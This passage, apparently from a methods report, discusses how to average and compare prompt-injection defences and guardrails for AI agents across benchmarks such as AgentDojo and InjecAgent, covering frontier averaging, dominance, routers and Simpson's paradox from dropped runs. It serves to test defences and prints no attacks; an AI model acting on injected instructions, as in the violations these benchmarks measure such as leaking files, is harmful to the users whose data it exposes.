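This matters less in Fawcett's setting, where the test sets are usually samples of the same data and a given threshold has similar error rates on each. Threshold averaging can also be misleading when it combines different guardrails, because a score of 0.7 from one may mean something quite different from 0.7 from another. An evaluator should therefore average each guardrail's results at its own thresholds before comparing the guardrails.

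On a chart of separate configurations, averaging at a fixed setting means averaging each configuration's points across benchmarks before drawing the frontier. Vertical averaging means drawing a frontier for each benchmark, then averaging the frontiers' heights at each violation rate.

### A frontier that no configuration reaches

Suppose X and Y both have a 5% violation rate on each of two benchmarks, and their success rates are as follows:

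| Configuration | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Y | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| Better of the two | 70% | 80% | 75% |

At a 5% violation rate, configuration X puts benchmark 1's frontier at 70% success, and configuration Y puts benchmark 2's at 80%. Averaging the frontiers gives 75%, but neither X nor Y averages more than 65% across the two benchmarks, so no random mix of them does either.

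The average of the frontiers can never be lower than the best configuration's average. With weights w₁ and w₂ for the two benchmarks:

w₁ · max(X₁, Y₁) + w₂ · max(X₂, Y₂) ≥ max(w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂)

The two sides are equal only when one configuration is best on every benchmark with nonzero weight. Otherwise, the averaged frontier combines results from different configurations on different benchmarks without showing that it does so.

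The 75% is valid if the deployer has a router, like the one described earlier, that can tell the two types of task apart before work starts. Average success falls to 72% if the router sends a tenth of each type to the wrong configuration, and to Y's 65% if it sends a third. These figures assume that the misrouted tasks are no harder or easier than the rest.

AgentDyn's tasks differ from most of AgentDojo's mainly in whether they need a change of plan halfway through, which is much harder to predict than whether a task involves banking or programming. An operator who could predict it might send the tasks that won't need a change of plan to CaMeL and the rest to another defence.

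With a reliable router, 75% may not be the maximum success rate. Suppose a looser setting of X gives 7% violations and 78% success on benchmark 1, and a stricter setting of Y gives 3% violations and 78% success on benchmark 2. Violations still average 5%, but success averages 78%. The operator gains by allowing more violations on the benchmark where each extra one adds more success. This makes sense only if violations on the two benchmarks are about equally serious and the cap applies to the average, not to each type of task.

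### What survives averaging

If one configuration dominates another on every benchmark, it also dominates on any average that uses the same positive weights for both. Each term in its average is at least as good as the other's, so the total is too. This is the safest kind of result to carry across benchmarks because the deployer doesn't need to know the exact mix of tasks.

A guardrail can dominate another on average without dominating it on every benchmark. On the equal-weight average of four benchmarks, DreamGuard catches more unsafe runs and has fewer false alarms than each of the six guardrails that Lin and colleagues compared with it. But it doesn't dominate any of the six on all four benchmarks. Its lead in false alarms comes largely from SafetyDrift, the benchmark on which they trained and calibrated it. Without SafetyDrift, its false-alarm rate averages 17.6%, and three of the six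 have lower rates, including Llama Guard 4 at 2.5%. DreamGuard still catches far more unsafe runs than Llama Guard 4, 76.1% against 42.1%, so neither dominates the other.

A configuration can also be dominated on every benchmark and still have the best average. Suppose P, Q and R all have a 5% violation rate. P succeeds on 80% of benchmark 1 and 20% of benchmark 2, Q on 20% and 80%, and R on 60% of both. P dominates R on benchmark 1 and Q dominates it on benchmark 2, but R averages 60% across the two, while P and Q average 50%. An evaluator who removed dominated configurations one benchmark at a time would discard R, the best choice for anyone without a router.

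Kapoor and colleagues keep their nine hulls of cost and accuracy separate instead of averaging them, and count how many each model is on. Gemini 2.0 Flash is on seven, GPT-5 on four and DeepSeek R1 on none. The count is a reasonable summary of which models are worth considering, but it doesn't measure how good they are. Every hull includes the origin, so an agent that does nothing would be on all nine.

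### Missing runs can reverse the order

Averages need common weights, and dropping failed runs can change the weights without anyone intending it. Suppose X and Y have the same violation rate, and a benchmark has 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. Y times out on 40 of the hard tasks, and the evaluator leaves those runs out:

| Configuration | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All scored tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
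| X | 45 of 50 (90%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Y | 40 of 50 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |

X is better on both types of task, but Y has the higher overall score because easy tasks make up five-sixths of the tasks counted in Y's score and only half of those counted in X's. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. If timeouts count as failures, Y's score drops to 42%. If the evaluator scores both configurations on only the 60 tasks that Y finished, and X solves its usual 30% of the ten hard ones, X leads 80% to 70%.

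Counting a timeout as a failure is usually fair when measuring success, since the user didn't get the work done. Violations are harder to score, because an agent may have leaked a file before its time ran out. Treating missing runs as safe would reward agents that crash, and dropping them would leave out any violations that occurred.

To account for invalid outputs, Wang and colleagues scored every model on the same 300 InjecAgent items and calculated two limits, one counting every invalid output as safe and the other counting it as a successful attack. Between 38.7% and 100% of outputs were valid, depending on the model. For the model with the fewest valid outputs, the limits are 61 points apart, so its position relative to most other models is unknown.

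When few runs are missing, how they are handled makes little difference. In the tool-naming study, 4.1% of Haiku's runs on Agent Security Bench failed under the original names and 5.9% under the neutral ones. The estimated rise in attack success was 13.2 points when failed runs were left out, 12.0 when they were all counted as unsuccessful attacks and 13.9 when they were all counted as successful ones.
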